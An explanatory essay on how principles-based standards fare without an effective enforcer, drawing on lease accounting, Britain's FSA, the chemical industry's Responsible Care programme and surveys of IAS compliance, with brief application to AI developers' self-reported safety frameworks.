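# Enforcing principles-based standards when no authority can test compliance

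## What is a principles-based standard, and what does an enforcer add to it?

A principles-based standard states an aim in general terms, and the people it applies to must work out what that aim requires in their own case. For example, directors must publish accounts that give a fair picture of their company, and a British bank must treat its customers fairly. Several developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have undertaken to keep the risk from their models at an acceptable level. A rule, by contrast, is precise enough for everyone to know beforehand what counts as a breach. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, while a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed is a principles-based standard. Most regimes mix the two, and many requirements fall in between.

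Somebody has to decide what the general words in a principles-based standard mean. Usually a court does, or a regulator that can inspect and fine, and most writing on principles assumes such a body exists. It is less clear what happens to the standard when there is no such body, or when there is one but it cannot find out whether firms comply. Accountants have faced versions of this problem for decades. AI developers, who mostly write their own safety standards and report on themselves, now face it too.

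### One lease, two tests

A company that rents a machine for nearly all of its useful life is in much the same position as a company that bought it with borrowed money. Older accounting standards therefore required companies to record a lease that amounted to a purchase (a "capital lease" in the United States, a "finance lease" elsewhere) on the balance sheet as an asset and a debt. For any other lease, called an "operating lease," the company reported the rent as an expense and showed no debt. Managers who wanted their company to look less indebted preferred operating leases.

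In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting standards, drew the line with numbers. Under its Statement 13 a lease was a capital lease if it met any one of four conditions:

- ownership passed to the lessee by the end of the term;
- the lessee could buy the asset at a bargain price;
- the term ran to 75% or more of the asset's estimated economic life;
- the present value of the payments came to 90% or more of the asset's fair value.

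The international standard, IAS 17, which the IFRS Foundation's chronology dates to 1982, had no such thresholds. Accountants had to judge whether the lease transferred substantially all the risks and rewards of ownership, with a list of indicators to help them. McGraw-Hill's textbook comparison with the American criteria shows that the international text used a "major portion" of the asset's life instead of 75%, and "substantially all" of the value instead of 90%.

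Suppose a machine is worth $1,000,000 and should last ten years. A company leases it for seven years and four months, for payments with a present value of $890,000, and has no right to keep it or buy it cheaply. The lease covers 73% of the machine's life and 89% of its value, so under Statement 13 it is an operating lease and no debt appears on the balance sheet. If the lease ran two months longer at the same rent, roughly $900,000 of debt would appear. Under IAS 17, the contract alone does not settle the classification. One accountant might argue that 73% of the life and 89% of the value is clearly most of what there is to own. Another might point out that the owner still carries the risk of a poor resale price. Both readings are defensible until someone with authority rejects one.

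The two tests rested on the same principle. *Is Lessee Accounting Working?*, a critique from the early years of Statement 13, quotes the American version, which is close to the international wording: a lease that transfers "substantially all of the benefits and risks" of ownership counts as a purchase. The American thresholds were an attempt to settle in advance what those words meant, but contract drafters could also see from them exactly how far a lease could go without counting as a purchase. Both tests are now obsolete for lessees because the newer standards put operating leases on the balance sheet too, as ELFA, the leasing industry's association, explains.

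Several parties are involved in a judgement like this one. The standard-setter writes the standards but does not inspect anyone. In the United States this is the FASB, while most other countries use the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), issued by the International Accounting Standards Board. The company prepares the accounts and applies the standards to its own transactions. Its managers know the business better than any outsider and have a stake in how it looks. The auditor, an outside accounting firm that the company pays, examines the records and gives an opinion on whether the accounts follow the standards. A securities regulator or a court can reopen the matter. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has also inspected and disciplined auditors since its creation in 2002.

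### Content before the act, or after it

The legal economist Louis Kaplow's distinction between rules and standards would separate the two lease tests by when they get their content, rather than by how vague they are. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) says that lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while an adjudicator gives a standard its content afterwards, when deciding what it required of the person who acted. He treats a law's level of detail as a separate matter, and does so again in a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012). A rule can be crude or intricate, and so can the reasoning of a judge who applies a standard.

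The timing affects who pays. Rules usually cost more to write, because the drafter has to work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who wants to obey has to predict the adjudicator's view, and the adjudicator then has to form one. If a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time anyone applies it, the rule is cheaper overall once it has been applied more than *W*/*s* times. If the extra drafting costs $800,000 and each application saves $800, the break-even point is a thousand applications. A standard makes sense for situations that are rare or hard to foresee. Kaplow adds that where people can find out cheaply what a rule demands, their conduct is more likely to match it than to match a standard whose content is decided later.

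All of this assumes that an adjudicator does eventually decide the case. Without one, nobody bears the cost of deciding cases, but the firm alone decides what the standard means, in private and one transaction at a time. If the company with the leased machine calls the lease an operating lease and no one can overrule it, the company's judgment determines what "substantially all" means in its accounts that year. A rule holds up somewhat better, because an outsider can work out whether 88 months is at least 75% of 120, but only with access to the contract.

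### Why principles need conversation and trust

Kaplow's adjudicator decides a single case, whereas Julia Black, a professor of law at the London School of Economics, describes a continuing relationship between regulator and firm. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, Black (2008) argues that making a rule more precise makes it more certain only up to a point. Beyond that, the gaps and inconsistencies that come with added conditions leave readers less sure what to do. On her account, certainty comes from a shared understanding among the firm, the regulator and whoever gives the final ruling. They build it through repeated, reasoned exchanges about what a principle is for and how it applies, which she calls regulatory conversations.

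Lease accounting offers some support. In 2011, staff advising the American and international boards wrote, in a paper on the IFRS Foundation's site, that practice under IAS 17 had evolved to ensure consistency. This is an official impression rather than a measurement, but it is what Black would expect of a profession whose members talk to each other. Her own example of how a principle can become much like an unwritten rule is the London Stock Exchange's junior market, where every company must retain an approved adviser. The market's rules set no minimum share of a company's stock that the public must be able to buy, but the exchange works with a figure of at least 10%, and the advisers all know it.

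Firms in such a regime carry what Black calls interpretive risk, the risk of reading the principle wrongly. *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) defines a wrong reading as one with which the final arbiter does not agree. This makes it hard to set the level of punishment. If the regulator penalises every honest misreading, firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and those rules will displace the principles. If it never penalises anyone, the principles lose their credibility. Regulators therefore have to trust firms to aim at the purpose, and firms have to trust regulators to be predictable. Black concludes that principles can strengthen this trust but cannot produce it from nothing.

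She does not offer trust as a replacement for enforcement, and one of her observations shows why. A firm that has to estimate how the regulator will read a principle starts to treat compliance as one more risk to manage, and non-compliance becomes an option to weigh against its likely consequences. People in the firm stop asking whether a course of action is right and start asking whether the firm is likely to get away with it. She leaves open how common this shift is, since nobody had yet studied it closely in a principles-based regime.

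### Interpreting, testing, punishing

An enforcer is a body that can interpret a standard, test whether firms comply with it and punish those that do not. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's financial regulator when Black was writing, did all three visibly because it relied openly on eleven short Principles for Businesses.

Most of the effort under Principle 6, which requires firms to treat customers fairly, went into interpreting it. The FSA turned the principle into six outcomes, one of which was that advice should suit the customer's circumstances. Firms proposed to prove this with satisfaction surveys. The FSA refused because financial products are opaque and a customer can be happy with one that does not suit her. Without the FSA, the surveys would presumably have counted as proof of fair treatment.

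To test compliance, the FSA read what firms sent in and also examined products from design through marketing to after-sales service. It also required firms to send mystery shoppers to their own sales staff and produce management information on the results. We can't tell from this whether customers did better, and when Black first described the programme, its effect on mis-selling was still unknown.

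The best-known case of punishment under a principles-based standard is Citigroup's. Five traders in its London office built a program that sold €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, and the bank then bought back €3.8 billion of them at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because no rule-writer had anticipated them. In 2005 the FSA fined the bank £4 million and took back £9.96 million in profit for breaching two Principles, on due care and on risk management. This is the strongest argument for principles, since a regulator with only detailed rules would have had nothing to charge the bank with. But the FSA needed to do little testing, because bond dealers across Europe had seen the trades happen. An enforcer can punish a breach with no visible effects only if it has some other way to detect it.

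Different bodies can do the three jobs. Trade associations and consultants can interpret the standard, though interpretation alone is only advice. Auditors can test compliance, and courts can punish violations.

### The Financial Services Authority, before and after 2008

In the years before the financial crisis, Britain became known for the FSA's "principles-based regulation", although the FSA's handbook still ran to several thousand pages. A 2007 FSA paper gave four reasons for relying more on principles: detailed rules had failed to stop misconduct, principles would last longer in a changing market, senior managers could read them, and firms would attend to the substance of regulation instead of the letter. Compliance Week later recalled that the FSA's chief executive, John Tiner, had called replacing detailed rules with principles "the natural next step". The FSA also had a commercial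 motive, because London was competing with New York for financial business. Henry Paulson, then US Treasury Secretary, suggested that the United States should move towards the British style.

The bank Northern Rock had to be rescued that same year, 2007. Tiner's successor, Hector Sants, at first held to the policy, as the trade press reported under the headline *Sants stands by FSA principles-based approach*. By 12 March 2009 he had changed his mind. "A principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles," he told an audience in London. According to *FSA Chief Executive Signals Regulatory Sea Change* (2009), a client note from the law firm Katten, he also promised more "intrusive and direct" supervision and called it "illusory" to think the FSA could operate on principles alone, partly because European lawmakers liked rules.

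The FSA kept its eleven Principles in force and changed how it enforced them, although the line about people without principles is often taken as a verdict on principles as such. *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants* quotes Sants insisting that the FSA had "not jettisoned" its approach. In the speech extracts in MPA's *FSA gets tough*, he said the FSA planned to hire 280 more supervisory and specialist staff by the end of 2009, an increase of 30%. The FSA also began to interview candidates for senior posts at the firms it regulated, and by January 2010 it had turned down 25 after 332 interviews.

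Black argues that supervision had been uneven all along. The FSA had pressed retail firms hard to treat customers fairly. Under political pressure to regulate lightly, it had mostly checked that the large banks had systems and reporting lines in place, and had left business judgements to their management. She suggests that the FSA's trouble may have been too little principles-based regulation of the demanding kind. That fits the idea that a standard works only as well as its supervision, but one regulator's experience in one crisis cannot establish it. Black notes that detailed rules did not do well in the crisis either.

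### Three ways for testing to fail

People often say that nobody can check a standard, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Sometimes no authority has the legal power to demand evidence from a firm or impose a penalty. Compliance is then self-reported, meaning that the firm states that it complies and no body with power over the firm checks the statement. A legislature can fix this by creating an authority, if it is willing to.

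In other cases an authority exists but cannot see the records that would show a breach. It can still publish interpretations and punish any breach that comes to light by accident. American audit inspectors had this problem in countries whose governments kept them out. Giving the authority new legal powers does little to help if it still cannot get access to the records.

The hardest case is when no known procedure can reliably show whether the firm has met the aim. The authority may have every power and every document and still be unable to tell, and the firm may not know either. The authority can confirm that the firm held the meetings and ran the checks it promised, which resembles the FSA's inspection of big banks' systems before 2008, but it can easily mistake that for confirmation that the firm has met the aim.

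Northern Rock belongs under none of these, because the failure there was neglect, which better management can fix. The FSA had authority over the bank and access to it, and on paper its monitoring was "close and continuous". In practice the monitoring was remote and ad hoc, while the rest of the organisation assumed that far more was being done.

More than one of the failures can be present at once with an AI developer, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains large general-purpose AI models. In its safety framework, the developer sets out which severe risks it will assess, such as help with building biological weapons, and what it will do at each level of risk. When it releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. In accounting terms, the developer writes the standard, prepares the accounts and often does most of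 the checking. Some governments have begun to legislate, but much of what a developer promises in its framework still depends on how the developer itself interprets the wording.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) advise governments to start with broad principles for the most capable AI systems, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are still immature, and to write more rules as knowledge grows. They make this advice conditional on regulators and third parties closely monitoring how developers comply, and on governments urgently building the capacity to do so. They assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Their case for principles therefore depends on an enforcer that, by their own description, was not yet ready. They also assume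 that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate more easily than it can write detailed rules. That is plausible where experts can recognise good practice when they see it, but much less safe where no reliable test exists, because more staff and better access to information would not show the regulator which practices are adequate.

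## Why would a firm keep a vague standard that nobody can test?

A firm that counts only costs complies with a standard if complying is no dearer than the losses it expects from doing otherwise. In symbols, it complies if

*c* ≤ *p* × *q* × *F* + *r*

Here *c* is the cost of complying, *p* is the chance that an enforcer examines the firm's conduct, *q* is the chance that the enforcer then judges it a breach, and *F* is the penalty. The term *r* covers whatever else the firm would lose by not complying, for example if customers leave or a scandal leads to new laws.

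This way of thinking goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose *Crime and Punishment* (1968) starts from the premise that societies cannot take obedience for granted and have to spend money on catching and convicting offenders. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury 2019) explains that Becker therefore looked for the mix of punishment and probability of conviction that keeps society's total loss lowest. The condition above is the same problem from the offender's side. It splits the chance of conviction in two because an inspector can look closely at a firm and still not be sure that it has breached a vague standard.

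Suppose that compliance costs $20 million, the penalty is $100 million and *r* is zero. These are invented figures.

| Situation | *p* | *q* | Expected penalty | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise rule, regular inspection | 0.5 | 1 | $50m | Comply |
| Vague standard, regular inspection | 0.5 | 0.3 | $15m | Do not comply |
| Vague standard, almost no testing | 0.02 | 0.3 | $0.6m | Do not comply |

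In the last case, the penalty would have to reach about $3.3 billion before complying was cheaper than violating the standard. A court is unlikely to impose that much for conduct that seven in ten adjudicators would have allowed. Many firms would go bankrupt before paying it, and laws on AI generally cap fines. A $3.3 billion fine also might not be best for society. A common rule of thumb sets the penalty at the harm done divided by the probability of punishment, but Craswell argues in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) that the best fine is lower than that under some penalty regimes and could be lower or higher under others.

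The table slightly overstates how much a firm saves by complying with a vague standard, because a firm that complies may still be judged in breach. If compliance cuts the chance of an adverse finding from 30% to 10%, rather than to zero, it saves the firm in the second row $10 million instead of $15 million.

### Vagueness without an inspector

Firms can also comply by degrees, and each extra step makes an adverse finding less likely. A cautious firm may therefore do more than a vague standard requires, in case the adjudicator is strict. Craswell and Calfee, in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, took up this problem at the US Federal Trade Commission in the 1980s. According to Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, it has been well known since then that more uncertainty can slightly raise or lower a firm's effort.

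Vagueness can make firms overcautious, but only if someone is likely to test their compliance. Suppose another $3 million of work would cut *q* by ten percentage points. When *p* is 0.5, that work saves the firm an expected $5 million, so the firm does it. When *p* is 0.02, it saves only $200,000, so the firm skips it.

Testing also affects whether firms want to know what a standard means. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary of the same research, reports that uncertainty harms firms when larger departures from the law are more likely to bring enforcement. Baker and Raskolnikov use this to explain why big companies lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will even accept less favourable rules if they are clear. A firm that expects no examination has much less reason to ask for clarification. The conversations between regulator and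 firm that Black relies on to give principles their meaning would then probably stop.

*Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. If there is a regulator, it can counter this by clarifying the law or by repeating that the law is still ambiguous.

### Reasons to comply that involve no fine

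When *p* is close to zero, compliance depends on *r*, which must be at least $19.4 million in the last row of the table, or on the firm caring about something other than cost. There is a serious case that these are often enough to make firms comply.

A firm may keep a vague standard to protect its reputation. Customers and investors can punish a company without proving anything to a court, and a well-known company has more to lose. Large firms may even pay to protect the reputation of their whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) gives the example of DuPont, which accounts for so much of the chemical industry that it could gain from improving the industry's image even if smaller firms contributed nothing.

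Professional norms, by contrast, change what people in the firm want. King and Lenox collect sociologists' arguments for this. A shared code can spread new values among the people who run plants, and executives are embarrassed when their peers see them lagging behind, even at a closed meeting. A code can also pass on useful techniques. Some of these save money, in which case *c* is negative and the firm needs no pressure.

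Firms may also comply because they fear stricter regulation if they don't. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe a model by Dawson and Segerson in which a critical number of firms cut pollution while the rest free-ride. The firms that cut pollution do so because the stricter regulation that would follow if the voluntary programme failed would cost them more. The prospect of a future enforcer can therefore influence conduct, as long as firms believe a legislature would notice the failure.

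In 1981, the American economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that firms have a reason to disclose their quality even without conscience or fear of government. Suppose five chemical firms have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and customers pay each firm according to the score they believe it has. If all five stay silent, customers assume each has the average score, 50, so the firm with 90 gains by publishing. The four silent firms now average 40, so the firm with 70 publishes too. The remaining three average 30, so the firm with 50 publishes. The last two average 20, so the firm with 30 publishes as well. The last firm can stay silent, but everyone can now work out that it scored 10.

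Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for safety standards, a firm would gain nothing by failing to comply and keeping quiet about it. Firms that complied would show it, customers would assume that silent firms had not complied, and *r* would deter violations in place of the fine.

### Proof and cheap claims

Unravelling only works if customers can verify what firms disclose. The firms in the example can stay silent, but they can't lie. Proof must also be cheap. If proving a score costs a firm the equivalent of 25 points, the firm with 50 would net 25 by publishing but 30 by staying silent with the two firms below it, so three of the five stay silent. Customers also have to know that the firm has a score to publish. A firm that has never measured its safety has nothing to withhold, which gives weak firms a reason not to measure.

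Now suppose that nobody can check the scores. The firm with 10 can announce a 90, and so can every other firm, so customers learn nothing and go back to paying every firm a price based on the average. The firm that really has a 90 gets no return on what it spends to keep that score. If it cuts back, the average falls, customers pay less, and the next-best firm faces the same choice. The used-car market has the same problem, since buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for a good one. Claims that are easy to make can still be informative when the speaker and the audience want much the same thing, or when the speaker expects false claims to be found out. But every firm wants to look safe, even if it isn't, and without a test a false claim may never be found out.

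Under a vague standard, a firm can claim to comply with little risk of being proved wrong, even if it opens its records to outsiders. An outsider with the right records can verify that a plant released 400 pounds of a solvent last year, but no record can establish whether the plant is doing enough to reduce its waste. The firm's claim may even be true under its own reading of the standard, and companies have long made such claims about their accounts. Since even the worst firms can claim to comply, outsiders can no longer identify them by their silence.

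If joining a voluntary standard improves a firm's image without requiring much change, the firms with the worst records have the most to gain, a problem economists call adverse selection. King and Lenox describe such a programme as a potential "smoke screen". A common code makes firms look alike, whereas outsiders could otherwise tell good firms from bad ones by how each responded to public pressure. After an accident, a firm can also cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

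### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry provides an unusually good test of these arguments. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Nash, writing for the US National Academies, observes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public sees as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), whose roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, created a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join.

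The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet it by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. A CMA board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The CMA did not require outside verification and had expelled nobody for falling short.

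Researchers could still see what members did, because the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has collected yearly figures on toxic emissions from individual plants since 1987. The plants report these figures themselves, so the data are imperfect, but few industries have anything comparable. If reputation can make firms keep a vague standard, it should have had a good chance of doing so here.

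King and Lenox used the EPA data for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. Large and well-known firms were more likely to be members, as the reputation argument predicts, but so were firms that polluted more than others in their sector, as adverse selection predicts.

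After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was small, at 0.045 points a year on a relative scale where the standard deviation among firms was 0.8. The contrast was sharper in absolute terms. The yearly rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while the members' rate rose by less than two. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped most among non-members, by turning public attention towards them.

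This does not establish that joining made firms worse. When King and Lenox controlled for each firm's fixed characteristics, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it is imprecise. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported more carefully. King and Lenox are more confident that the programme did not make members improve faster.

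Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought even this was hard to conclude from the earlier study, because firms that find pollution hard to cut may join the programme for help, which would make it look less effective than it is. They also distrusted the output figures King and Lenox had used to estimate plant size, because a plant whose production fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

To solve this, they looked for influences that would push a firm into the programme without directly changing emissions at the plant under study. For instance, local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, which would make its Louisiana plant a member too. The pressure in New Jersey should have no direct effect on pollution in Louisiana, assuming Dow does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

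*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this approach to data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would cancel nearly four years of progress. I would not put much weight on the exact number, because an earlier version of the paper, with 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee and put the effect between a 2% decrease and a 12% increase. Neither version found evidence of a substantial reduction.

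Public pressure seems to have reduced this industry's emissions, which the public could see, without making membership of Responsible Care a sign of anything about a firm. King and Lenox report that total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period they studied. Lenox told a student newspaper, The Duke Chronicle, that the main causes were public pressure and more efficient production (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

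*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) provides some direct evidence on disclosure. It reports that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, called 192 Responsible Care plants with nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question. When the group repeated the survey in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information. Plants that refused a campaigner on the phone might still have answered a customer, but if silence had harmed them, more would presumably have talked.

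### Why accidents were different

The same programme appears to have made plants safer, although the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66 per 100 plants. They also reported that accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes fell by 5.75 per 100. That is more than the fall in accidents overall, which is hard to explain if the first group is part of the second.

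The most likely reason firms followed a safety code and neglected a pollution code, when nobody enforced either, is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, put the losses from American chemical accidents at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Serious accidents are also hard to hide or explain away. In terms of the condition, the firm recovers much of *c* through the accidents it avoids, and *r* is large. A firm can have good reason to keep a vague standard that nobody enforces if it would suffer much of the harm itself.

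Even this effect may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995–2010, they found no significant reduction in accidents among members. The benefit may have been limited to the early years, or other firms may have caught up.

### Adding outside auditors

When claims are easy to make, the obvious remedy is to have someone check them. Responsible Care introduced peer reviews in 1996, and from 2005 it required every member to be certified by an independent auditing firm every three years. Researchers can therefore compare the same programme with and without outside checks.

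Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' emissions before and after the change with those of non-members, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. Li and colleagues made the same comparison for accidents at 1,460 plants and also found no significant effect. They had suggested that certification might still help with pollution, where the programme had been failing, but they relied on an early version of the emissions study, and the published article does not support that suggestion.

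What the auditors checked probably explains much of this. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft, notes that certification only required firms to have processes for setting, assessing and meeting environmental goals, and did not set a level of emissions. The audits made firms more likely to be examined, but a firm with orderly paperwork and high emissions could still pass. The penalty, expulsion, was also weak. Critics had long doubted the threat because the association had never expelled a member for non-compliance. A higher chance of examination (*p*) does little when the chance that it catches a violation (*q*) and the penalty (*F*) stay close to zero.

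Certification has a better record under ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems whose audits were the model for Responsible Care's. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies in which plants certified under ISO 14001 cut emissions more than uncertified ones. ISO certification may have the better record because firms choose to seek it, so a certificate can distinguish the more committed among them, whereas every Responsible Care member had to be certified.

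Precise targets don't guarantee success either. The EPA's 33/50 programme asked companies to cut certain emissions by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, and researchers still disagree about whether it worked. Nicole Darnall and Stephen Sides pooled nine studies of voluntary programmes. The trade magazine Environmental Protection reported on their work in *Study* (2008), under a headline saying that such programmes fall short of expectations. The article also included the claim that specific and challenging goals lead to better performance.

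King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body, which the political scientist Joseph Rees judged highly successful. The institute dealt with fewer companies, and they competed less with each other. It also assessed plants itself and could take its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it did twice. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says more generally that effective voluntary programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation, and also need a clear and impartial way to evaluate compliance.

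## Did companies that claimed to follow accounting and governance standards follow them?

The nuclear industry's institute could report a badly run plant to a federal commission, but the International Accounting Standards Committee (IASC), which wrote the international standards until 2001, had no such body to turn to. In the 1990s companies mostly adopted its standards, known as IAS, by choice. They stated in their annual reports that their accounts complied, and generally nobody with power over them checked whether they did.

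Companies had something to gain from stating that they followed international accounting standards. In IR Impact's *Standard practice* (2000), Lufthansa's head of investor relations said that foreign analysts had not understood the airline's German accounts and had marked its shares down for lack of transparency. After Lufthansa adopted International Accounting Standards (IAS), which put many of its leased aircraft on the balance sheet, far fewer analysts called to ask for clarification.

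The same article reports on a survey in which David Cairns, the IASC's secretary-general until 1994, read the accounts of 125 companies that used IAS. Many of those that claimed full compliance did not fully comply. Paul Pacter, a project manager at the IASC, accepted the findings but said the committee had neither the authority nor the resources to make companies comply. It also could not second-guess the big accounting firms that audited those companies.

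Cairns and several academics found many cases in which a company departed from a standard while claiming or implying that it complied.

### The requirements companies broke

*Acceptance and observance of international accounting standards* (Street, Gray and Bryant, 1999) examined the 1996 accounts of major companies from around the world that claimed to comply with IAS. It concentrated on standards that the IASC had recently revised and found significant non-compliance. Some companies kept gains and losses out of the profit statement, or called them "extraordinary" when they did not meet the strict definition. Others left out required information about pensions or revalued property. Companies with operations in countries with hyperinflation failed to restate the figures for those operations, and many companies mishandled goodwill.

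Goodwill arises when a company pays more for a business than its net assets are worth. Under IAS 22, the buyer had to record the excess as an asset and write it off against profits over no more than 20 years. Suppose a company that earns $50 million a year pays $500 million for a business with net assets of $300 million. Writing off the $200 million of goodwill over 20 years cuts its reported profit to $40 million a year. Writing it off over 40 years cuts the profit to $45 million a year. If the company instead deducts the goodwill from its reserves on the balance sheet, it can keep reporting $50 million. Street and colleagues found companies that exceeded the 20-year limit and others that charged goodwill to reserves.

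A 20-year limit is a rule, even in a mainly principles-based set of standards. Companies broke it anyway, so vague wording cannot explain all the non-compliance.

Street and Gray then studied a larger sample, the 1998 accounts of 279 companies that referred to IAS. They published the results in a 2001 monograph and summarised them in *Factors Influencing the Extent of Corporate Compliance with International Accounting Standards* (2002). Non-compliance was again significant, and worst for required disclosures. Companies complied better if they referred only to IAS, rather than to IAS alongside national standards, and if a large international firm audited them. Compliance was worse among companies based in France and better among those based in China, so it did not simply rise with the maturity of a country's financial markets.

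Street and Bryant, in *Disclosure Level and Compliance with IASs*, found that companies listed in the United States also complied better, as did those whose audit opinion specifically covered IAS. The audit opinion may not have caused the better compliance, since a company that already intends to comply has less to fear from asking for one.

### Partial claims

For his second survey, Cairns read the 1999 annual reports of 165 listed companies that referred to IAS. He describes the results in a chapter of UNCTAD's *International Accounting and Reporting Issues* (2003), a United Nations review. He sorted the companies into 11 categories, which the table below condenses to six.

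| How the company referred to IAS | Companies |
|---|---|
| Claimed full compliance | 102 |
| Claimed to follow national standards that themselves complied with IAS | 4 |
| Claimed compliance, with stated exceptions | 13 |
| Claimed only that its accounting policies complied with IAS or were "based on" them | 8 |
| Used IAS to fill gaps in national standards, or for selected items | 25 |
| Gave only a reconciliation, a summary or a description of differences | 13 |

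Cairns called the weaker versions "IAS lite". Seventeen companies listed their exceptions. For example, the Austrian brick-maker Wienerberger said it had charged goodwill to reserves on purchases up to the end of 1996, and the drug company Merck said it did not disclose its dealings with related parties. A careful reader of these accounts knew that they departed from the standards, but not necessarily how much difference this made.

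Other companies merely implied that they did not fully comply. Benetton said it followed Italian law and the Italian profession's principles, and used IAS where those gave no guidance. The Dutch bank ING said it used IAS "where possible", a phrase it left out of the accounts it filed with the American securities regulator.

The IASC had itself encouraged some of these claims by persuading companies in the 1980s to state that they complied with IAS as well as their national standards. By 1987, more than 100 listed Canadian companies did so. Companies could easily make this claim while IAS were few and flexible, but as the IASC tightened the standards, a company could stop complying without changing its accounting. By 1999, only two Canadian companies in Cairns's survey still claimed to meet both sets of standards. Cairns thought both should have dropped the claim, and they did so a year later.

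### Departures that companies did not mention

Cairns was most worried by about 20 companies that seemed to break the standards they claimed to follow, or left out required information, without telling readers. Accountancy Age's *Lax auditing undermining IASC goals* reports that at least 20 companies claimed full compliance while using policies that conflicted with the standards. If they were all among the 102 companies in the table, about one in five claims of full compliance was doubtful.

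Some of the accounting was odd. Rieter, a Swiss engineering group, counted shares in chemical, insurance, industrial and banking companies as "cash equivalents", a category meant for holdings that are almost as safe as cash. Panafon, a Greek telephone company, bought another company for cash but accounted for the deal much as if the two had merged, a method that creates no goodwill. Panafon said this was "in accordance with IAS".

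Cairns could sometimes compare a company's IAS figures with those it prepared under American standards, which revealed differences that an outsider would otherwise have had little reason to suspect. Fiat left Case, a manufacturer it had bought in November 1999, out of its accounts for that year because it could not practicably get the information in time, but it included Case in the figures it reconciled to American standards. The mining company BHP and the phone-maker Nokia treated their pension plans under IAS as if the company owed only fixed contributions. Under the similar but more detailed American standards, they treated the same plans as promises of a set benefit, which can leave the company with a much larger debt.

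Omitted information is harder to notice than a strange number. In his first survey, Cairns criticised the Swiss drug company Roche for not disclosing everything required about its business in different regions. A Roche spokesman told IR Impact that he was confident the company complied fully, and that for competitive reasons it did not generally break down the sales of individual drugs by region. Those may not have been the figures Cairns found missing, since a breakdown by drug is more detailed than one for a whole business. But competition gives any company a reason to read a disclosure requirement narrowly. *Introducing More IFRS Principles of Disclosures*, a later paper on proposals to replace specific disclosure requirements with principles, warns against relying on good faith when companies have strong reasons to withhold information and lose little by doing so.

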